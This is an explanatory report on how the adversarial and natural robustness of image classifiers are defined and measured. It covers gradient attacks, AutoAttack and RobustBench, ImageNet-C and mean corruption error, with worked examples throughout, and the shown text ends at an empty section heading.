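# Adversarial and natural robustness of machine learning models: how each is measured and how they relate

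## The two kinds of robustness and the terms used to describe them

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. Researchers mostly study two kinds. Adversarial robustness concerns changes chosen to cause a mistake. For example, an attacker might shift the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, causing a model that had labeled the photograph correctly to get it wrong. Natural robustness concerns changes that arise without that intent, such as snow, a blurred lens, a noisy sensor or a photograph taken in another country. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make roughly the same distinction in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, between "worst-case, human-crafted" changes and "benign but unpredictable" shifts.

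### Classifiers and their errors

Most of the research uses image classifiers, which are functions that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. Each image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its labels match the known labels on a large collection of examples. Researchers then run the classifier on a test set, a collection of images they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. "Clean" means only that nobody has altered the images.

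Two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, come up often. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with each image stored as 3,072 numbers. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, and researchers usually test on a set of 50,000 of them in 1,000 categories, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

It helps to picture every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per number. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain, a classifier cuts this space into regions, one set of regions for each label, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. Somewhere in the space lie the points that the classifier gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in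 Noise*, call the collection of all such points the error set, E, and define both kinds of robustness with it. Write p for the distribution that ordinary images come from, and q for the distribution of the same images after a random corruption such as noise. Then:

- corruption robustness = P[x ∉ E], for x drawn from q
- adversarial robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε], for x drawn from p

The first definition is the probability that a corrupted image falls outside the error set. In the second, d(x, E) is the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, so the formula gives the probability that no error lies within ε of the image. Both definitions assume, as Ford and colleagues state, that the change doesn't affect the correct answer, so a noisy picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. The first definition also extends easily to new photographs, if q represents pictures taken elsewhere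 or in another way.

Nobody can map all of E for a real network or compute d(x, E) exactly. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for the error nearest to x, and report the nearest one it finds.

### Norms and budgets

Adversarial robustness depends on how the distance d is measured and on the value of ε. Distance is usually measured with a norm, which turns a list of pixel changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry in the list. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

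An image with only four numbers, each on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, shows how the two norms differ. Changing the numbers by (3, 0, −4, 0) gives an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Changing them by (3, 3, 3, 3) gives an ℓ∞ norm of 3 and an ℓ2 norm of √36 = 6, so the second change is smaller in ℓ∞ norm but larger in ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change every pixel by the full limit, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. When every number changes by the same amount, the gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of about 443.

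The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge of the model make up the threat model. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right under an attack within that budget. You can learn very little from a robust accuracy quoted without its norm and budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same task, because an image already in E is at distance zero from E and so within any budget.

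Researchers use norms to approximate whether two images look the same to a person. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close together in norm do look alike, but images that look alike can also be far apart in norm. For example, rotating a photograph slightly changes many pixel values by a lot. Norms have the same problem with common corruptions. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, give the example of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Changing even one pixel from black to white produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 255.

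If every corrupted version of an image stayed within the attacker's budget, a model's accuracy on corrupted images would be at least as high as its robust accuracy, because a model that withstands every change within the budget also withstands the random ones. But fog and motion blur usually exceed that budget by a wide margin, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and researchers have to test whether adversarial robustness helps against them.

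### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a model adversarially robust is to attack it while it learns. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on image x with correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

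minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, for instance every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack on one image, and the outer minimum is training. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the procedure searches for changes that raise the current model's loss, then updates the parameters on the altered images. The search has to start again for each batch because the model has changed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that this makes the method require up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

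Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a wide network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a strong attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Those figures are no longer records, but Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, still counted lower clean accuracy among the method's well-known drawbacks.

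### Who makes the change, and how the results are combined

The phrase "worst-case, human-crafted" combines two properties that can vary separately. "Human-crafted" describes the source of a change, which can be an attacker or the world. "Worst-case" describes how results are combined over many possible changes. A strict test counts the model as right only if it is right under the worst change, while a more lenient test averages the results. All four combinations of source and test exist.

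| | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes the change | Pixel changes fitted to each image, within a budget | One printed patch meant to work in many scenes |
| The world makes the change | The hardest of several neighboring video frames | Noise, blur and simulated weather at set strengths |

The pixel attacks in adversarial training are the familiar example of changes made by an attacker and measured by the worst case. The best-known test of changes that come from the world, measured by the average, is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and built it by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions are computer-generated imitations of the effects of weather and cameras, but they count as changes from the world because nobody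 tuned them to fool a particular model.

The adversarial patch is harder to categorize because it involves both an attacker and an average over conditions. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that an attacker can print and place in any scene to make a classifier output a label of the attacker's choice, whatever else the scene contains. The attacker does not know the scene when making the sticker, so the design problem, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, is to find the patch that works best on average over images, locations and transformations.

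Video supplies the opposite pairing, natural changes with worst-case scoring. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked a frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, and had people remove any neighbor that did not look like the original. They counted a classifier as correct on a video only if it was correct on every remaining frame. Although the frames had not been altered, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 67.5% on the chosen frames to 52.5% on the worst ones in one of their two datasets. They note that their score would be identical to ordinary adversarial robustness if the set of neighboring frames were replaced by the set of all images within ε.

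Engstrom and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the scoring rule, since they scored the same family of changes both at random and in the worst case. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. Under one random choice of rotation and shift, standard classifiers kept what the paper calls reasonable performance, though with losses of up to 30%. When the researchers tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as an error if any of them caused a misclassification, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They also ran an intermediate version, which draws k random combinations and keeps the worst. With k = 1 this is a random test, and as k grows it approaches the full search.

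Robey and colleagues formalize that middle ground as probabilistic robustness, which counts an image as safe if at most a small fraction ρ of the allowed changes cause an error. If ρ is 0.01, the model must be right on at least 99% of the allowed changes to an image, so rare errors that only a determined attacker would find do not count against it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small input changes tailored to the classifier. This accurately describes the two standard tests, which therefore differ in the source of the change, the scoring rule and usually the size of the change. If a model does well on one test and badly on the other, any of these three differences could be the reason.

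### What authors mean by "natural robustness"

The terminology is muddled, especially for natural robustness. Adversarial robustness is at least specified with norms and perturbation budgets, but Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of non-adversarial robustness and found that formal definitions were largely absent.

Mądry and colleagues use "natural" for unaltered images, so their natural accuracy is clean accuracy. In *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a paper on learning to classify from few examples, natural robustness means only accuracy under Gaussian noise (random amounts, drawn from a bell curve, added to the pixels). Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, use the term as a synonym for non-adversarial robustness in general. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a more mathematical version,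 in which a function takes an image and a setting, such as the lighting, and returns the image as it would look under that setting. The purpose is to adapt adversarial training to such changes.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, are much stricter, counting a shift as natural only if the test images are unmodified, such as newly collected photographs. They would class simulated fog as synthetic, along with adversarial examples. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, accept corruptions as natural but mostly test changes in background. Backgrounds are their main example of spurious features, which occur with a label in the training data but don't define it, as water does with boats. Liu and colleagues use the broadest definition.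 Their natural category includes the ordinary ImageNet test images and also a set of pictures of objects from viewpoints selected by an attack method, which many people would call adversarial.

Ford and colleagues compare robustness to attacks with robustness to corruptions. Taori and colleagues group corruptions with attacks as synthetic changes, and ask whether robustness to these changes carries over to unmodified photographs. Because of this difference, one paper could report a close connection between adversarial and natural robustness and the other a weak one without any disagreement about the facts.

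In this report, natural robustness means staying correct under any change that wasn't chosen to fool the model. It has two main parts. Corruption robustness is average accuracy on images altered by noise, blur, simulated weather or compression. Robustness to natural distribution shift is accuracy on unmodified data that differs from the training data, such as photographs from another place. Drenkow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that reads street signs. Snow in Florida is a rare event in the environment where the system already works, whereas moving the system to another country changes the environment itself, with new signs, languages and scenery. Changed backgrounds can fall under either part, depending on whether someone edited the pictures or took new ones, so this report labels those results "changed backgrounds".

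### Two opposing expectations

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Both scores depend on the same error set, E. If E lies close to ordinary images, an attacker can reach it with a small change and random noise will sometimes push an image into it, so training that moves E farther away should improve both scores. Ford and colleagues conclude that research on adversarial robustness and on corruptions should be done together, and they recommend that anyone proposing a defense against attacks also test it on benchmarks like ImageNet-C.

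Moayeri and colleagues expect adversarial training to reduce natural robustness. Suppose a model recognizes boats by their hulls alone. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can then use all of it to alter the hull. If the model also relies on the water, the attacker must spread the budget over more features. Adversarial training therefore encourages the model to use the water, which makes it less reliable when a boat is on a trailer. Liu and colleagues, who compared 55 models, likewise report a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within a given network design.

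The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because Ford and colleagues reason mainly about noise and Moayeri and colleagues about backgrounds. Adversarial training could move the error set away from ordinary photographs in every direction that noise is likely to take, and the model could still misclassify the boat on the trailer.

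## How attack platforms and benchmarks measure adversarial robustness

Checking either expectation requires measuring adversarial robustness, and the result depends on how well the attack searches. If an attack finds a change within the budget that causes a mistake, the model is vulnerable on that image. If it finds none, the model may be robust on that image, or the attack may have missed a change that works. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a model still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly after an attack, its true robust accuracy on those images could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

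Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change can fool the model. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially if the model was not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds, which they obtain by attacking the models. These are usually much tighter, but their accuracy depends on the strength of the attacks.

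### From one gradient step to many

The main attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses this list once:

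x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, upward where the gradient of the loss is positive and downward where it is negative. For an image with four values, a gradient of (0.02, −0.05, 0.01, −0.01) and a budget of 8 brightness levels, the attack adds (8, −8, 8, −8), and the predicted rise in loss is 8 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.72. No other change within the ℓ∞ budget has a larger predicted rise, so FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the prediction can be poor for a change of 8 levels.

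Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value. If a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel can come back down, which can't happen in FGSM's single step. Researchers often start PGD from a random point within the budget and run it several times, because a search that only follows the local slope can get stuck.

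Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD as the attack inside adversarial training, also popularized reporting accuracy under PGD as robust accuracy, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). But the tester has to choose several PGD settings, including the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Poor choices weaken the attack and raise the measured robust accuracy, which is a problem when the inventor of a defense also chooses the settings used to test it.

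### Gradient masking

Even a carefully tuned PGD attack can fail if the gradient contains no useful information. Gradient masking occurs when a defense hides or distorts the gradients without removing the model's errors.

A simple way to cause gradient masking is to rescale a model's outputs. Suppose a classifier gives raw scores of 10, 7 and 4 to three classes, and the first class is correct. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which here is about 0.95. Multiplying all the scores by 100 keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every image, so the error set E is unchanged. But the probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that a computer typically rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. A tester who used only these attacks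 could report excellent robustness for a model that is no harder to fool than before.

Real cases are usually less obvious, and the inventors of a defense can easily fool themselves. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues identified gradient masking as a common failure and defeated, fully or in part, seven defenses from a single conference. Talluri (2026) recounts this work in *Auto-ART*, which combines a review of robustness testing with a testing tool. One remedy is an adaptive attack, which a tester designs for a particular defense after studying how it works. Another is to include attacks that don't need gradients. Random noise is an easy extra check because it doesn't need them either.

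### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of the tester's choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses AutoAttack in its experiments, lists them as follows:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at particular wrong classes
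- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at particular wrong classes
- Square Attack

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when the loss stops improving, each time going back to the best point so far. It also keeps some momentum from the previous step:

z = Π( xₜ + αₜ · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

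The first line is an ordinary PGD step, and the second mixes it with the direction of the last move.

The DLR loss handles the rescaling trick. Write s_y for the raw score of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores of any class. In its basic form, which aims at no particular class, the loss is

DLR = − (s_y − the highest score of any wrong class) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

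Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Scores of 1,000, 700 and 400 also give −0.5, so scaling up the scores doesn't flatten the loss. A positive value means the model has misclassified the input. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the target class's score and slightly changes the denominator.

FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, whereas Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. Square Attack is a black-box attack, using only the model's outputs. It changes randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. It is less efficient than an attack that follows a good gradient, but masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

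AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes scores for one defended CIFAR-10 network under several attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, and these scores clearly show the benefit of combining attacks.

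| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| FGSM | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, 30 steps | 52.22% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| The worst of the results above, image by image | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

The strongest single attack in this group, PGD with 100 steps, leaves the network with 51.07% accuracy. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack lowers that to 49.73%, so another attack succeeded where PGD failed on more than 1% of images. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look 12 points more robust.

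Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### Platforms supply attacks, benchmarks publish scores

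Attack platforms are free software libraries that implement many attacks. They include CleverHans (2016), Foolbox (2017), IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (2018) and ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), which comes from Liu and colleagues' group. The user supplies the model and images and chooses the attack and budget, so two labs can use the same platform correctly and still publish results that can't be compared.

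A benchmark fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attack, applies them to many models and publishes the results. Benchmarks also work well with attack platforms. For example, Croce and colleagues' project page for RobustBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, shows how to download a defended CIFAR-10 model and attack it with Foolbox. On 50 images, Foolbox's basic PGD attack leaves the model with 58% accuracy. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowers that to 54%, and adding the DLR loss lowers it to 52%. This is only a demonstration, since each image accounts for two percentage points. The model's official accuracy under the full AutoAttack is 59.53%, which is higher even though the attack is stronger, so the 50-image results are not a reliable estimate of the model's robustness.

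Standardizing the choices in an evaluation doesn't help if the choices are bad. Croce and colleagues repeat criticisms that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged results over attacks instead of taking the worst, used excessively large perturbations, and tested defenses under threat models they weren't trained against. Averaging seems the most serious of these mistakes in a test of worst-case performance, because adding a useless attack would raise every model's score.

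### How RobustBench works

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for different threat models. CIFAR-10 has one for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and one for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has an ℓ∞ leaderboard with a budget of 8/255, and ImageNet has one with a budget of 4/255. These budgets assume brightness values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is 8 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 equals 127.5 on that scale, but if it were spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, each would change by only 2.3 levels. Scores on the ℓ2 leaderboard will therefore tend to be higher than those on the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

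Croce and colleagues restrict their leaderboard to models that standard attacks can test fairly. A model must in general have nonzero gradients, which rules out defenses that round the input to a few levels. It must give the same output every time, because randomness makes gradients noisy and means that the model can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. It also can't run an optimization loop while classifying, since computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. They argue that defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, because they exclude even good defenses of these types. The restrictions still seem reasonable because they make the scores more trustworthy.

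RobustBench also requires a public paper describing the method, and the developers must share the trained model so that the RobustBench team can evaluate it independently. The team can temporarily list a model based on the developers' own AutoAttack results, but marks the entry as unverified.

AutoAttack can still fail on a model that follows all the rules. A white-box attacker, who knows everything about a model, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who sees only its outputs. If Square Attack, the black-box attack in the set, breaks many images that the gradient-based attacks could not, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack issue a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks.

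The leaderboard accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. This policy was prompted by a model from Xiao and colleagues, whose paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, with Square Attack responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%, which showed that AutoAttack had still overstated the model's accuracy by 11 points.

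For well-studied models, attacks agree much more closely. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks in 2021 differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Many people had tried to find further errors within the perturbation budget by then, though this doesn't prove that none remain.

### The leading scores in 2026

The table gives the top entry on each leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ figures come from a May 2026 copy of the project page, and the others come from a February 2026 copy of the leaderboards.

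| Leaderboard | Budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack | 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ attack | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attack | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | no attack | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | no attack | 79.93% | 71.08% |
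| ImageNet, corruptions | no attack | 81.38% | 67.55% |

The scores in the last three rows measure corruption robustness, averaged over corruption types and severities. The lists use the heading "Robust accuracy" for both these scores and the adversarial ones, but the two can differ greatly. An ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 73.46% on the corruption list and 0.00% under either attack.

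Small gaps near the top of a leaderboard mean little. On ImageNet, the top model leads one from Liu and colleagues by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 images in the standard test.

The lists are also out of date. The newest entries on the May 2026 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list date from 2024, and the list omits at least one higher published result. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 50 million generated images to train a large model, which reached 74.97% robust accuracy under the same perturbation budget in their own AutoAttack evaluation.

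The scores also reveal little about how much clean accuracy a defense loses. The ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 list is a weak baseline. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, close to the leader's 93.68%, but the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. Bunzel also matched the defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. By that measure, the defended models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of all the matches were approximate, because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

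Bunzel ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, but the May 2026 list on RobustBench's project page ranks it second, at 73.10%. The lower figure may reflect an additional attack, because RobustBench lists the lowest known result. A stronger attack that lowers one model's score by about two points can change which model ranks first.

### Recent work on the reliability of the tests

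Researchers were still finding problems with attack evaluations in 2025 and 2026. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists weak attacks, masked gradients and badly chosen settings as causes of substantial overestimates of robustness, much as papers did in 2018. Talluri describes two newer cases of masking. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some combinations of training settings. This matters for benchmarks because a model trained with TRADES can satisfy all of RobustBench's entry rules. Kassis and colleagues, also in 2025, tested defenses that use an image generator to clean up each input before classifying it. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few of its random outputs. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both problems,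 the apparent robustness collapsed. RobustBench would have excluded these defenses for their randomness, so this case tends to support its rules.

Flawed attack software can also make robustness measurements unreliable. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that many comparisons of attacks use different models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attacks rather than models. It tests many implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best known result. Testers can use the ranking to choose a good implementation, since implementations of the same attack, such as PGD, can differ in quality.

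Shortcuts in the standard test appear to be less harmful. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which posed no threat to its models, and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That difference is acceptable when comparing models within one paper, but it is almost as large as the 0.61-point gap between the top two models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list.

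All of these problems make models look too robust, except sampling error, which can go either way. In at least one case, a mistake made a defense look less robust than it was. Zhang and colleagues published adaptive attacks in 2024 against a defense that combines several resolutions of an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that a bug in their code let the changes reach as much as 160/255, which is 20 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and more than half the brightness range. With the limit enforced, the defense kept some of its robustness. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack obeys the threat model, so testers should measure the size of the changes as well as count the model's errors.

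### Robustness curves

Even a perfect attack run at one perturbation budget measures accuracy only at that budget, and the choice of budget can determine which model appears more robust. A robustness curve avoids this by plotting accuracy against the budget.

The obvious way to draw one is to repeat the whole attack at many budgets. Liu and colleagues instead look for the smallest successful change to each image, using a binary search. Suppose that an attack with a budget of 16 fools the model on some image. The search next tries 8. If that works, the smallest successful budget is at most 8, and the search tries 4. If 4 fails, it tries 6, and so on. Each try halves the remaining range, so ten tries narrow a range of 16 brightness levels to about 0.016. Call the result r(x), and set it to zero for images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Then

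accuracy at budget ε = the share of images with r(x) > ε

This definition of adversarial robustness follows Ford and colleagues, but replaces the true distance to the error set with r(x), the smallest change that the attack found. Since an attack can miss closer errors, r(x) may be larger than the true distance, so the whole curve is an upper bound on robustness.

A small example shows why the curve is useful. Imagine two models tested on the same five images:

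| | r(x) for the five images | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 0, 1, 3, 10, 12 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Model A is twice as accurate as Model B at an attack budget of 4, but Model B is much more accurate at 8, and the two are about equally accurate at 16. Testers who each used only one of these budgets would reach different conclusions about which model is more robust.

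In 2021 Tang and colleagues reported that Transformers were more robust to attacks than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues found no additional robustness. Convolutional networks, the older design, build up their analysis of an image from small neighborhoods of pixels, whereas Transformers can relate distant parts of the image from the start. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the different budgets in the two studies.

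This explanation is plausible, particularly for models without adversarial training. The ordinary ImageNet network on RobustBench scores 0.00% at a budget of 4/255. If two ordinary networks both score zero, testing at that budget can't show whether one would have done better against smaller changes. A full curve of accuracy against budget would show this, which is why Liu and colleagues used curves to compare their 55 models. The method also works for natural changes, with corruption severity on the horizontal axis instead of the attacker's budget.

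## How benchmarks measure natural robustness

Natural robustness is easier to compute than adversarial robustness because the tester doesn't have to search for errors. They run every model on the same altered or new images and count the mistakes. The score is therefore a direct estimate of accuracy on that kind of image, rather than an upper bound that a better attack might lower. Choosing the images is hard because nobody can list all the ways the world may differ from a training set, so each benchmark covers only a few of them.

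### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. The benchmark applies each type of corruption at five severities to 50,000 test photographs, which produces 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so each photograph has its own fog cloud. They also designed one extra corruption for each group, which is why some later papers, such as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), count 19 types.

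Developers may train on other corruptions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ones in the benchmark because they want to measure how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types.

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Write E(s, c) for the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Then

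CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

mCE = the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruption types

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. For instance, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They note that any other reference model would also work.

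Here is an example with only two corruptions and invented numbers, where each corruption error is already an average over the five severities:

| | Clean error | Error under noise | Error under brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| New model | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The new model's CE is 60/80 = 0.75 for noise and 20/40 = 0.5 for brightness, so its mCE is 62.5%. Because mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the model's accuracy. The model's average error is 40%, so it classifies 60% of the corrupted images correctly, not 37.5%. AlexNet's own mCE is 100% by definition, although in this example it classifies 40% of the corrupted images correctly. A model can also score above 100%, as SqueezeNet, a small network, did with an mCE of 104.4%.

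The division also gives some errors more weight than others. If the new model's error rate under brightness changes fell by 10 points, its mCE would fall by 12.5 points. The same improvement under noise would lower mCE by only 6.25 points, though either improvement would raise average accuracy by 5 points.

Papers report corruption results differently. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) gives plain average accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both average error and mCE, but takes its AlexNet errors from another paper and notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. Two published mCE values may therefore have been calculated with different AlexNet errors.

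In the invented example, the new model's error is 20 points below AlexNet's in every column, including clean error. Each corruption raises both models' error by the same amount, so the new model's better mCE comes entirely from its better clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second score, Relative mCE, accounts for this by subtracting each model's clean error before dividing. For noise this gives (60 − 10)/(80 − 30) = 1, and for brightness (20 − 10)/(40 − 30) = 1, so the new model's Relative mCE is 100%, the same as AlexNet's. Similarly, among real networks, clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50 and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative corruption robustness.

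### Problems with file formats and severity levels

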